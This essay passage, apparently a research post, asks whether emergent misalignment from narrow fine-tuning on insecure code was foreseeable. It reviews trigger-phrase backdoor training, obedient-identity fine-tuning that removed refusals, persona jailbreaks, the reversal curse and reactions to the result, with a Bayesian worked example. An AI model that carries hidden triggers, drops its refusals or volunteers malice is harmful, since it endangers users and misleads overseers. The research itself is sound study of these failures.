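Some evidence from before February 2025 suggested that fine-tuning could quickly switch on an existing character. Alpaca, for example, had needed only a fraction of the training data to become more truthful. In January 2025, *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) repeated the obedient-identity training on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Ten training steps raised the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 99.80%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to 0.77%. The training could have produced these results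 by switching between characters that the model already had, or by teaching the model first to begin by agreeing and then to begin by refusing.

Other evidence showed that fine-tuning could confine harmful behavior to a narrow condition. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful answers to requests containing a short trigger phrase, mixed with 100 refusals of requests without it. The model then gave the most harmful kind of answer to 63.3% of test requests that contained the phrase and 4.2% of those that didn't. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful answers with no refusals, the rate was 91.8% without any trigger. The model learned the limit from the 100 refusals, and the insecure-code dataset had no comparable examples of good behavior. Before the emergent misalignment result, then, this experiment was mild evidence that bad behavior would spread if the training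 data had no examples that limited it.

In his April 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans proposed a similar explanation, that the training had rewarded malicious behavior in code without any offsetting pressure to stay aligned elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues later found that a model's internal states on the test questions, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward. The harm therefore appeared in places that depended partly on structure the model already had. Both points support the ease-of-fit argument, but they came after the result, so researchers could not have used them to predict it.

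### Insecure code as evidence of malice

Even if training does favor a character over a rule, that character could be a careless adviser rather than a villain. The jailbreaks don't help answer this objection, because they used characters who were already described as villains.

The best reply is that the flaws in the dataset were hidden from the user and continued throughout. Ben Hoffman, a writer who commented on the result, added that much of the bad code and other bad conduct in the training text may come from the same source, people who mess things up on purpose. If so, a model could learn from ordinary text that sabotage in one area goes with sabotage in others. The security-class control by Betley and colleagues later gave this reply some support.

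A researcher could have predicted the reply, but only with this particular dataset in mind. The jailbreaks showed that models can play villains, but not which training data will evoke one. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to produce numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911, and some misalignment followed. Someone who expected models to infer malice from malicious conduct would probably have predicted no effect, because writing down 666 harms nobody and reveals little about a person's intentions.

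### Facts that fine-tuning fails to carry over

The best evidence against treating training like a prompt came from a study of simple facts. In September 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". They used invented celebrities so the models couldn't already know the answers. One training sentence identified Daphne Barrington as the director of the film *A Journey Through Time*. When later given such a description, a model was no more likely to produce the right name than any random word, according to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

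People who have just learned who directed a film can usually name the director when given the film, or the film when given the director. A language model can too, if its prompt states who directed the film. Researchers in late 2023 therefore had a clear example of fine-tuning teaching a model less than a prompt does. Evans also managed that project, so he helped document both a striking failure of fine-tuning to generalize and, less than two years later, a striking success.

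The contrast has since become better established. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero on the reversed questions because it always preferred names it had seen as answers during training. With the same training sentences in its prompt, the model got nearly every question right. They also tested simple logic with made-up words, such as whether the model could conclude that all troff are yomp after learning that all troff are glon and all glon are yomp. Fine-tuning beat chance, but the prompt worked much better. The study appeared in May 2025, too late to inform a forecast, but it shows that anyone who had generalized from the reversal curse would have been right about facts like these.

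The reply is that models already know about villains from pretraining. Both studies deliberately used information that pretraining couldn't have supplied, to test what a model could learn from the new data alone. Storing a new fact and then reasoning from it is a different task from just making a familiar character more likely. Joshi and colleagues had already outlined this reply in 2023 when they remarked that training may only change which answer a model picks.

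An exception in the later study also fits. Lampinen and colleagues invented a world of 110 categories of animals and objects, keeping the real relations between them but replacing their names and other real words with nonsense. Fine-tuned models answered some reversed questions about this world correctly, though still less often than prompted ones. The researchers suggest that the models could also infer the answers from other facts in the data. Fine-tuning thus seems to generalize better when what it teaches belongs to a coherent body of knowledge, such as what a model has learned about a character from thousands of books.

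Step 2 requires a model to infer from a deed that the character is a villain. Models practice this kind of inference throughout pretraining, whenever they predict an unsigned passage. That is a reason to doubt that the reversal curse would block step 2, even though stories teach models the opposite direction, from villain to deed.

For characters, later work even found cases in which training generalized more than prompting, such as the lists of bird names and German cities. The expectation that fine-tuning would generalize less than prompting was therefore right for invented celebrities but not for some characters. Before 2025, the reversal curse was a good reason to be uncertain about step 3, but poor evidence that the step was false.

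### How far should the evidence have moved a forecast?

A worked example helps to separate evidence that should change someone's mind a little from evidence that should settle the matter. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Let *H* be the hypothesis that training a chat model on narrow bad conduct makes it behave badly in general, and suppose that a researcher in early 2023 gives it a probability of 10%. Bayes's rule for a piece of evidence *E* is

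$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The starting odds are 1 to 9. The success of the persona jailbreaks should multiply them by a small factor, say 1.5, because a prompt that names a villain could work about as well on a model that learns only narrow lessons from fine-tuning. That raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, a probability of 14%. The truthfulness result should count for more, say a factor of 3, because it involved fine-tuning and a trait that spread to new topics. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 4.5 to 9, a probability of 33%.

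However, the two results aren't fully independent, because both are partly evidence that models contain characters that can be switched on. Someone who already believes this because of the jailbreaks learns less from the truthfulness result.

An extreme case shows how much this could matter. Suppose that bad conduct can spread only in a model with such characters, and that if *H* is false there is still a one-in-three chance that models have them. Suppose also that the jailbreaks are twice as likely to succeed if the characters exist, and that the truthfulness result is impossible if they don't. The two results then have exactly the factors above, 1.5 and 3, when considered separately. But their combined factor is only 3, because the truthfulness result already proves that the characters exist, so the jailbreaks provide no further evidence.

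| Evidence | Combined factor | Probability of *H* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| Persona jailbreaks | 1.5 | 14% |
| Both results, if fully independent | 4.5 | 33% |
| Both results, in the case of overlap above | 3 | 25% |

On these assumptions, the probability of *H* would be between 25% and 33%, since the truthfulness result also gave researchers evidence about fine-tuning that no jailbreak could provide. A researcher who began at 10% would need a combined factor above 9 to consider *H* more likely than not, while one who began at 30% would need a factor of only about 2.3, so people with different starting points could reasonably have disagreed about whether to expect the effect. Whatever the starting point, the jailbreaks account for the smaller part of the combined factor.

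*H* is also much vaguer than what Betley and colleagues found. "Behaves badly in general" could describe a model that makes more mistakes on every subject, refuses fewer harmful requests, adds security holes to related programming work, or answers a bored user with dangerous suggestions. If a researcher gives *H* a probability of 33% and thinks these four outcomes equally likely, the last one, in which the model volunteers malice, has a probability of only about 8%. The truthfulness result might even justify a lower figure, because spreading carelessness would explain it at least as well as malice would.

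A vague prediction that training will have strange side effects is easier to get right than a specific one, and deserves less credit, because it would be correct whether the model started praising dictators or writing in rhyme. The size of the effect was even harder to predict, because it depended on details that a correct theory of characters would not have led anyone to check, such as the length of the answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment from narrow fine-tuning was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. For example, a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones.

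On this evidence, it would be fairer to fault researchers for not running the test than for not expecting the result. A probability of 8%, or even less, can justify an experiment when the outcome would matter and the test is cheap to run. In 2024, many research groups could have fine-tuned a model on a few thousand examples and then asked it some ordinary questions.

### Who made the connection, and when

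In October 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote that known role-play jailbreaks had inspired their training examples for the obedient identity. They found that the idea worked better in fine-tuning than in prompts. This is a clear early case of researchers using a persona jailbreak to predict what fine-tuning would do. However, they predicted compliance, and they told the model which identity to adopt.

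The persona researchers also knew of each other's work. Joshi and colleagues cited the finding by Deshpande and colleagues that certain personas make ChatGPT more toxic. A month later, Shah and colleagues cited Joshi and colleagues, with whom they shared an author. So by November 2023, a small circle of researchers knew all the pieces of the argument. Shah and colleagues sensibly called for more work on the "model psychology" of language models. But in the main text of their paper, they drew lessons about misuse and did not forecast what fine-tuning on bad conduct would do.

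Betley and colleagues didn't reach their result by reasoning from persona jailbreaks either. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*, a collection of reactions from the week of the announcement, they had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own trained behavior. When asked how well aligned they were with human values, the models gave themselves low ratings, and the team decided to check. Before publishing, the team also surveyed researchers who hadn't seen the results, giving them a long list of possible outcomes that included the real ones, which the researchers found highly surprising.

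Many people nevertheless said afterward that the result was obvious. Mowshowitz thinks most of them were misremembering what they had believed. He examines two claims to have foreseen it. Colin Fraser, a commentator on chatbots, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised by it. He had predicted only that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, which is a vague forecast. The other candidate was an April 2024 paper, *Refusal in LLMs Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which showed that researchers could remove a model's refusals by suppressing one direction in its internal state. As Mowshowitz points out, that gives no reason to think a model trained on insecure code will start praising Hitler, especially as models trained this way still refused many harmful requests.

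Other reactions show what informed people would have guessed. A commenter known as Teortaxes had expected a general loss of ability and some narrow bad habits, such as offering to hack something when asked to look at server code, which is close to what a sceptic would predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, said he wouldn't have predicted the outcome. The pseudonymous commenter roon came closest to the persona argument. He was surprised by how far the effect spread from bad code, but not by the effect itself, because he already thought of a chatbot's persona as something that training picks from the characters available in pretraining. He may well have held this view earlier, but he connected it to the result after seeing it.

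The essayist Gwern asked whether there was at last hard evidence for the "Waluigi effect", a nickname used on AI forums since 2023 for the idea that training a model to be a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. Of the older ideas, this is perhaps the closest to a prediction of emergent misalignment, since it implies that a small push could turn the Assistant into something like its opposite. Gwern's question also implied that the idea had lacked good evidence until then.

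Some people who explained the result in hindsight also made testable predictions. In the same week, the pseudonymous writer Janus predicted that weaker models would show a shallower version of the effect and stronger ones would connect the training data with deeper traits. Schreiber and Goldstein later found a larger effect in bigger models, though other studies have cast doubt on how much size matters. Fraser suspected that the training had reversed what OpenAI taught GPT-4o in post-training, and proposed repeating the experiment on a model that hadn't been post-trained. By April 2025, Evans had reported the effect in models that hadn't yet been trained on human preferences, which counts against a simple reversal.

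The fuller persona explanations came later still, from OpenAI in 2025 and Marks and colleagues in 2026, when the result was already known. Even after these explanations, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason narrow data generalizes so broadly as contested.
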